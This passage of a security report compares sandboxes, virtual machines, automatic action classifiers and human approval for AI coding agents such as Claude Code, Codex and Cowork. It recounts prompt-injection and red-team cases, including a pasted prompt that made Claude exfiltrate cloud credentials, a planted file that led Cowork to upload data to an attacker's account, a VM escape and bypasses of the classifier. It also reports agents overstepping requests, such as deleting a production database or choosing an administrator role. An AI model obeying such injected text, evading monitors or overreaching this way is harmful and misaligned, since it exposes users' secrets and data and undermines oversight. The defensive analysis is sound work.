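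The list of allowed domains starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer about each new host. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the approval expires when the command finishes. In permission-bypass mode, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless a stricter setting prevents it. A developer who turns on both the sandbox and bypass mode could therefore believe the network is closed when it is mostly open.

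### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Sandboxed commands can read credential files by default, so the limit on network access is the main obstacle to a hijacked command sending a private key to an attacker.

A network limit is also weak without file limits, because a command could change a program or startup file that the developer's shell later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 article that introduced the sandbox, therefore describes both limits as necessary.

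Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so a developer or administrator has to name the files and environment variables that commands may not read. They can also mask a secret, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only into requests to approved hosts. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is still an experimental feature. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file altogether, so tools that need it to log in stop working in the sandbox.

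Masking makes a secret harder to steal but does not prevent its misuse. If PocketOS had masked the token its agent used to delete the database and had approved the hosting provider's address, the proxy would have inserted the real token and the deletion would still have gone through.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It does not say how many employees or sessions it measured, or for how long.

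The figure measures interruptions and does not show how many of the eliminated prompts would have concerned harmful actions, or whether employees read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic says users approve 97% of prompts, so the protection lost may be small. The figure also predates auto mode, whose users already see few prompts, so the sandbox would save them fewer interruptions.

### Codex's defaults and the difficulty of Windows

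OpenAI's Codex sandboxes commands by default. The table compares the defaults in Anthropic's documentation with those in OpenAI's. The last entry for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer system of limits, still in beta.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Writing, when the sandbox is on | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders |
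| Reading, when the sandbox is on | Most of the computer | Almost anywhere |
| Network, when the sandbox is on | New hosts need a decision | Off |
| Git's data in the project | Hooks and configuration protected | Whole Git folder read-only |
| Windows without WSL | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |
| When the sandbox cannot work | Commands run without it | Codex refuses limits it cannot enforce |

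If the developer turns on network access for Codex's commands without also turning on the separate network proxy, the commands can connect anywhere. Codex's web search is a separate tool that, by default, retrieves results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of loading live pages. This reduces exposure to hostile text but does not remove it.

On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only inside WSL. This limitation matters for accidents as well as attacks. The developer whose working files disappeared during a clean-up was using Claude Code on Windows.

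Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why such a boundary is hard to build. When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Windows has a built-in sandbox for applications, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may need a shell, Git, Python and whatever other tools the task requires. The team also considered Windows' disposable virtual machine but rejected it because Codex has to work on the developer's own files with the developer's own tools, and because Home editions of Windows do not include it.

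The team's first version needed no administrator rights. It limited file writes reliably, but its only restriction on network use was to give programs settings that pointed to a dead address. Many ordinary tools used these settings, but a malicious program, or a harmless one with its own networking code, could ignore them. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and considers it too risky.

A firewall could enforce the limit, but Windows offered no rule that matched only the commands Codex had started. A rule for the Python interpreter would have blocked the developer's own scripts, and a rule for the developer's account would have blocked everything. OpenAI therefore created separate Windows accounts for sandboxed commands and blocked outbound traffic from one of them. The design needs administrator rights during setup. It probably helps endpoint detection, although Wiesen does not mention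 this. An EDR sensor records the account that each process runs under, so an analyst could tell these commands apart from the developer's own.

### A separate computer inside the computer

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs it and keeps it separate from the real computer, called the host. A sandboxed command uses the host's kernel, the core of the host's operating system, which refuses forbidden requests. A program in a virtual machine uses the virtual machine's kernel instead, and the host's files are not available to it unless someone shares them.

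The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a Linux virtual machine. Many office workers cannot judge whether a shell command is dangerous, as a developer often can, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The user chose which folder to share, and credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no program outside the boundary that could exempt individual commands from the limits. In Claude Code, a hostile prompt or a careless click can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

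Anthropic later relaxed the design. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, broke when it was updated and sometimes needed a database on the host.

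Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that in current local sessions, Cowork also reads and edits files and fetches web pages directly on the host, subject to the application's own permission checks. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines any code that Claude runs. That argument is good for malicious scripts but weaker when hostile text leads the agent to misuse its file tools, because only the application's checks can then prevent harm.

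In July 2026, researchers escaped from Cowork's virtual machine and read credentials on the host Mac, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. New Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. They can reach files on the user's computer only through the desktop application and only in folders the user has connected.

### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

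In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's security emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt read like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt.

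The result leaves little doubt that this prompt worked reliably. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 80% to almost 100%. But the exercise covers one prompt and one employee, so it cannot show how often employees would paste such a prompt or how well other prompts would work.

Anthropic also reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. The difference probably has a lot to do with who gave the instruction. Claude's defences against injection depend on noticing a conflict between what the user wants and instructions in other text. Here the user had supplied the harmful instruction, so there was no conflict. A classifier that compares actions with the request has the same problem. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the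 same thing.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the connection. The sandbox's default settings provide only part of this. They leave credential files readable, and in Manual mode an employee who trusted the email might well approve a connection to the unfamiliar address. To be reliably protected, a company would have to hide the credential files and make the domain list strict. An EDR rule for agents that open credential files, such as Elastic's, might have raised an alert, but unless it also blocked the action, the credentials could have been sent out before anyone read the alert.

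After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added distinctive text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Security teams that use agents to investigate incidents face the same risk, because the agents may read the attacker's instructions in the case files.

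### An approved domain and the wrong account

Data can also leave through an address on the allowlist. Someone outside Anthropic reported such a leak in Cowork. The virtual machine had to be able to contact Anthropic's service for Cowork to work. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account.

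The proxy had checked which server would receive the data but not whose account it would go to. Anthropic says it used to treat an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which in this case included uploads to any customer's account.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and rejects any that carry a key other than that machine's own session token. The check could not run on Anthropic's servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's program. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

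The repair works because a Cowork session has only one legitimate account with Anthropic. A code host such as GitHub is harder to handle because a developer may use several accounts and dozens of repositories. Checking the account also would not have stopped the malware in the Nx attack, which uploaded stolen data to the victim's own GitHub account.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a narrower check for Git. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real GitHub token and gives the agent a limited credential. When the agent pushes changes, the proxy checks that they are going to the configured branch before it adds the real token. This would block an upload to an unexpected repository, but somebody has to write a similar check for every service that can receive data.

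Companies therefore have to decide how much to trust each destination. OpenAI (2026) says its policy for employees who use Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its published sample settings allow OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and block a public site for sharing text. OpenAI cautions that allowing a destination does not establish that it is trustworthy. OpenAI ties employees' Codex logins to its company workspace, but that would not by itself stop a program from sending someone else's key to an approved domain.

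### What endpoint detection loses

Companies that were considering Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR software could not inspect the virtual machine. A sensor on the host records a single hypervisor process, whether Claude is running a test or deleting a project. The sensor may also record changes to the shared folder, but would probably attribute them all to the hypervisor.

| Where the agent's commands run | What EDR on the laptop can record | What a hijacked command can reach by default |
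|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Each process and its command line | Most files for reading, the working folder for writing, and approved hosts |
| Cowork's local virtual machine | One hypervisor process | Shared folders and approved hosts |
| Cowork in the cloud | None of the commands | The session's files and approved hosts |

The EDR product's behavioural rules do not fire inside a virtual machine, and an analyst cannot reconstruct the process tree there. The product could at most stop the whole virtual machine, not one harmful process within it.

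The loss is smaller than it sounds, because isolation also puts some of what EDR protects out of reach. A script in a virtual machine that has no access to the host's saved passwords cannot decrypt them, so the credential rules that topped Sophos' blocked list would have little to detect. The script also cannot install background jobs on the host the way Claude Code did on the Mac that Elastic investigated. Keeping credentials out of the virtual machine works equally well whether the threat is an attacker, a user's mistake or a model doing more than it was asked, so nobody has to work out which it is.

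Visibility matters more for the files that the agent is supposed to change. Suppose a malicious package runs in the virtual machine and alters source code in the shared folder. The developer later runs that code on the host. A process tree from inside the virtual machine could identify the package. Without one, an investigator has only the altered code and a record that a hypervisor process was running at the time.

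The leak to the attacker's account is a weaker argument for visibility. EDR on the host could not have observed the upload, and even a sensor inside the virtual machine would mainly have recorded a connection to an address that Cowork contacts constantly. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own logs, which show only a successful, authorised request once hostile text has caused an agent to send data out.

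In May, Anthropic responded to the companies by letting administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, which it acknowledged was not the same as live monitoring. By November, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream of events, which removes much of the delay. But the stream still does not replace an EDR sensor. It cannot stop a process, and according to Anthropic, it leaves out the text of shell commands unless an administrator turns on a separate setting. It also records the agent's tool calls, not every program that a command starts. If an installation script launches three more programs, the stream may contain only the original installation command.

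OpenAI combines endpoint alerts with agent logs for its own use of Codex. The alerts flag suspicious activity, and the logs help show what the user had asked for. This works only if the endpoint product can record the activity, which it can do for commands in an operating-system sandbox but not for commands in Cowork's virtual machine.

An unmonitored virtual machine is also attractive to intruders who are already on the computer. Elastic's detection rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* therefore monitors the host for other programs changing the files that Cowork's virtual machine boots from. A company that runs agents in its own virtual machines could install an EDR sensor in each one, but it would then have another set of machines to maintain.

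### Setup, blocked work and exceptions

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the effort as minimal for the built-in sandbox on macOS, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. The built-in sandbox causes little slowdown, whereas a virtual machine has to start a whole operating system.

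The greater nuisance is probably that sandboxes block ordinary work. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect even to an approved host, because they do not use the proxy, which is the sandbox's only route to the network. On macOS, Git cannot reach a remote repository over SSH, a common way to log in to code hosts. An agent asked to fix a failing database test may therefore be unable to run it.

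The usual remedy is to let some commands run outside the sandbox. A developer can list these commands, which then run with the developer's full access. Listing a script in the project folder is particularly risky, because Claude can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the developer normally has to approve the retry, but in permission-bypass mode it runs without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries, but more tasks will then fail.

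A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a component the sandbox needs is absent, though an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Anthropic learned from incidents in its own test environments in July 2026 that it needed a way to verify that its sandboxes were really sealed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

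### What stays outside the boundary

Even a correctly configured sandbox covers only part of an agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not confine hooks or local MCP servers, and Codex's does not confine local MCP servers either. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, so that the boundary also covers hooks and local servers. A company can give its developers a standard container, but Claude Code does not require one, so the company needs other software to stop them from running the agent outside it.

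Local and remote MCP servers need different precautions. A company can read a local server's code and pin its version, but the server may have wide access to the laptop. A remote server cannot read the laptop's files directly, but its operator can change the server's behaviour after the company has approved it. Anthropic suggests trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

Administrators can disable local MCP servers in Cowork. If they leave one enabled, the agent can use that server's permissions. An agent whose code runs in a sealed virtual machine can still delete records from a production database if an MCP server on the host accepts the request.

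## Experiments on approval: people compared with an automatic check

When no boundary blocks a harmful action, such as deleting a database record through an approved MCP server, the last chance to prevent it is for the developer or a second model to review it before it runs. In 2026, Anthropic compared these two kinds of review directly, and outside researchers tested Anthropic's automatic reviewer on harder cases.

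### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern routine commands and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of Codex's automatic reviewer, reports that the reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

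Users do not approve everything Claude puts in front of them. They reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a developer may reject a plan because it is a poor design, so the gap does not show how many commands users would refuse if they read them all.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let an interpreter such as Python run any script, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had a similar rule. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in permission-bypass mode,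 and without an automatic reviewer those sessions would probably go unreviewed.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, 73% of whom knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. The developers who knew of one approved actions no more carefully than those who did not. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the rest for six of the seven types of action. All of these results rely on developers' accounts of their own habits, which may not be accurate.

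### How the action classifier decides

In auto mode, the action classifier mainly reviews shell commands and network operations. Claude Code suspends users' broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because those rules would let the riskiest commands run without the classifier's review.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Flagged actions go to a second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. This reduced false alarms to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from roughly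 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Claude Code withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier. It also withholds Claude's explanations, so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic added both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This supports the argument that a monitor needs the user's request to judge an action.

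Withholding the results makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If Claude cancels a computing job by its number, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude found the number in a reliable list or guessed it. Anthropic has restored a little of the missing context. Before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. A separate program scans files, web pages and command output for prompt injection before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if it detects any.

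In auto mode, no instruction from the user can clear the blocks that Anthropic calls hard denials. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command personally. Ordinary blocks cover actions such as deploying to production or opening a tunnel that exposes a local service to the internet. Claude Code opened such a tunnel in permission-bypass mode on the Mac that Elastic investigated. A user can clear most ordinary blocks by describing the exact action. For example, an explicit request to overwrite a branch's history authorises Claude Code to do so, but "clean up the repo" does not.

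Administrators can add rules in plain English and list the company's trusted repositories and services. A developer's own exception can override one of the company's ordinary blocks. To ban an action outright, a company needs a hard denial or, more reliably, a permission rule that Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and normally looks for a safer method. Agents can be persistent, as Codex was when Sophos blocked its download, so repeated blocks pause auto mode and Claude Code asks the user to decide. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In an unattended run, the blocked action does not run and Claude continues with the task. The final safeguard in an interactive session is therefore a permission prompt, which the user may be in the habit of approving.

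### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

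The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943 commands, 800 more than the person alone but only six more than the classifier alone. Adding the person to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting the developer at every prompt.

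The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands may have been hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so it is also possible that one or two of them account for most of the classifier's misses.

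People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. The decline could also partly reflect who was still being tested at that point, because testers who clicked through quickly may have reached the fiftieth prompt more often. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would not remove this problem unless all sessions were equally long.

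The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, and some may have mainly wanted to finish. A developer would also know which files and servers mattered. These differences make 13.6% an unreliable estimate for ordinary work, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result. If developers blocked commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still block only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

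The choice of commands matters more for the classifier's 89%. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an excessive step towards something the user asked for, such as the full administrator role that Claude chose when an employee wanted read-only billing access. The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions probably better reflects how the classifier handles those cases, and Anthropic has no matching figure for people. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

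The study also did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from the separate test on employees' sessions. Even at that rate, a session of 100 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. Such a block usually does little harm, because Claude tries another way.

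The result also suggests that a SOC should treat a user's approval in an agent's log as weak evidence that a command was safe. If people approve about 97% of prompts overall and 86% of clearly dangerous ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which hardly changes the odds that the command was harmful. The classifier's approval is stronger evidence because it allowed 11% of the dangerous commands and about 99.6% of harmless actions. That is a ratio of about 0.11, which would divide the odds of harm by about nine. These figures are rough because they combine different groups of people and actions, and the classifier's ratio would be much closer to 1 for commands whose danger is hidden.

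### Inattention or misunderstanding

Anthropic's study does not show why the testers approved the commands. Some may not have read them, while others may have read them without recognising the danger. Fewer prompts would help with inattention, but people who misunderstand a command need a clearer description of what it will do. In Wiz's test of symbolic links that pointed outside the project, even a careful reader could have approved the edit because the prompt did not show the link's real target.

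*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) cites research which found that repeated exposure to browser warnings can reduce attention to them. It also says that no one had studied how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. Two months earlier, Anthropic had measured the outcome of such decisions, but not the reasoning behind them.

Some evidence suggests that effort alone is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work that sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. The participants were checking work rather than approving single commands, but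 a developer who approves a script after a quick look at its name could make the same mistake.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a reversible change to local files, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

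Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves developers' own projects and real consequences.

However, the two percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they could be misleading if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Such a difference in flagging is plausible because an attempt that the classifier blocks may be enough to get a session flagged, which would add many harmless sessions to the flagged auto-mode sessions.

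Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People who do delicate work on production systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, and their sessions would have more opportunities for serious harm. Only assigning the mode at random could separate the effect of the classifier from these differences. The data still show that manual approval fails in real work as well as in a test environment.

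### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that the classifier would allow. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how the company inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering a range of failures of varying severity. The company also used existing tests for monitors. It gave Anthropic the successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and about where data may go.

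Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks not shared with Anthropic are the better test, because it could have patched the classifier against each of the others. If the classifier originally missed 12% of these too, halving that rate and adding the new misses gives just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The 7% is not an estimate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. An attacker who can study the classifier and keep trying might do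 better than Apollo did in two weeks.

The miss rates come only from Anthropic, as Apollo's article does not give them. Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents. Its article does not settle how much information a classifier should receive. More context helps the classifier judge an action, but it also gives hostile text another way to reach the classifier and makes each check slower and more expensive.

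### Prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test complete agents against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts per model and setting. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. The models tested were Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, whose automatic reviewer is called Auto-review.

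| Agent and setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each of the three models |
| Claude Code, permission-bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Codex, full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The Claude results are better evidence about the models than about the classifier. With the classifier off, 0.09% would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The drop in Codex, from 137 successes to 42, is larger, but it does not isolate the reviewer's effect either, because full access removes the sandbox as well as the review.

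Zero successes also do not prove that the risk is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to end the same way, so if each of the 72 scenarios is counted only once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. That could make the newer Claude models look worse, if they share its weaknesses, or better, if Anthropic has since fixed those weaknesses. The testers also used their own connection to the browser instead of the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI supply, which have additional protections.

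The Codex figure was already out of date when Anthropic published it on 7 August. Trajectory Labs had tested the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review the week before publication. The update could have changed the result in either direction, so a fair comparison would need a new test.

Auto-review did better in OpenAI's own tests of an earlier version. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, a drop they attribute mainly to cases that were not very serious. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI measured denials among actions it had submitted to the reviewer, whereas Trajectory Labs counted attacks on the whole agent. Auto-review skips actions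 that the sandbox already allows, so some of the successful attacks may never have reached it.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method in four of those seven cases, so the user was asked about only three actions. Three prompts are far less tiring than 720, but Auto-review's judgment matters only if the sandbox safely contains the 9,280 actions inside it. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review into approving some harmful commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a security guarantee.

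Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubted that any classifier could stop an attack in which a project's instructions include installing a harmful package as a normal setup step. Less than three weeks later, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with an attack that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

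### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study independent of Anthropic, had already found much higher miss rates on a different kind of task. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on software systems in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. They then compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with their own record of what each request authorised.

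Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the request, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved much the same effect by editing the files that record a system's state. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

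Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not see the results as contradictory. They chose requests that would be hard to interpret, and reasonable people might disagree about what some of the requests authorise. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic made the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Still, developers give vague instructions in ordinary work too.

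These are also the tasks where a person should have the greatest advantage, because the developer knows which database or folder they meant. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Anthropic tested people on these tasks, so the tester study does not show that the classifier is better than the user at recognising a plausible command aimed at the wrong target.

### Commands that hide their effects

People and the automatic check both have trouble with a command that starts another program, because the text of the command may not reveal what that program does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. It deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another that has different build instructions.

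Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request could lead to harm. They used an open-weight model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. The runs without approval used a different agent program, which may explain some of the gap.

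They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter reviewer would not solve the problem. When given only the conversation and the command, the researchers' own reviewer reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. A developer answering a permission prompt has much the same information, unless they open the tool's code.

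Their alternative, called Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, disconnects the network, runs the command and records which files it changes, which credentials it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command and restores the saved copy if the model blocks it.

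Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the general tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. Both versions used the same reviewer model, so the improvement came from better information. An EDR sensor records many of the same events, but usually without access to the user's request and after the changes have taken effect.

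Wu and colleagues tested their own system, partly on tasks they wrote, and none of the tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper. A malicious tool could act harmlessly when it detects a trial run, or wait and do its damage later. Caper also cannot undo anything that happens outside the container, which is why it disconnects the network. When Cursor's agent asked the hosting provider Railway to delete PocketOS's database, a trial run would have recorded only an attempt to contact Railway, and the reviewer would have had to judge the request without seeing its effect.

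## Product documentation: which records of agent activity can be collected

Caper evaluates a command by comparing its effects with the user's request. A security team investigating an alert also needs to see the request and the effects, but these are usually recorded in different logs. Product documentation describes which of these logs a company can collect and what each one omits. It does not show how well the logs help detect attacks, although vendors' announcements often imply that they are useful for this.

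### Four sources of records

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent's user account alter it? | Does it arrive in time to block an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR events | Processes, command lines, file changes and connections | The request, changes made inside remote services, and activity in unmonitored virtual machines | Not normally, because the sensor has higher privileges | Yes, if a blocking rule matches |
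| Network logs | Destination, time and data volume, plus content if a proxy decrypts it | Local commands and files, and traffic that bypasses the proxy | Not normally, because they are stored elsewhere | Yes, but only for connections |
| Agent telemetry and hooks | Requests, tool calls and approvals, with most content off by default | Much of what a command does after it starts | Often, unless an administrator locks the settings | Hooks can block, but telemetry arrives afterwards |
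| Provider's transcripts | Requests, replies, tool calls and their results | Local hooks and settings, other companies' models, and sessions outside the company's account | Not once the provider holds them | No |

The provider's transcripts contain the request and are hard to tamper with, but they are only useful after the event. EDR can stop an action, but it has to determine whether to do so without access to the request.

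### Claude Code's telemetry and hooks

Claude Code can send records of its activity to a company's own log system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists events for prompts, tool calls, permission decisions, MCP connections, plugins and hooks. A company has to turn the export on, and even then the records omit most content by default. They include the length of a prompt but not its text, and they show that a shell command ran, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but not the command itself.

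These defaults would have been of little use in Anthropic's security exercise, in which an employee pasted in a prompt that told Claude to send out cloud credentials. The log would have recorded the prompt's length and that some tool calls succeeded, but not the text of the prompt or commands. A company can log that text by turning on two separate settings. With both on, the log would have contained the harmful instruction and any command that carried it out. Logging command output and file contents requires further settings.

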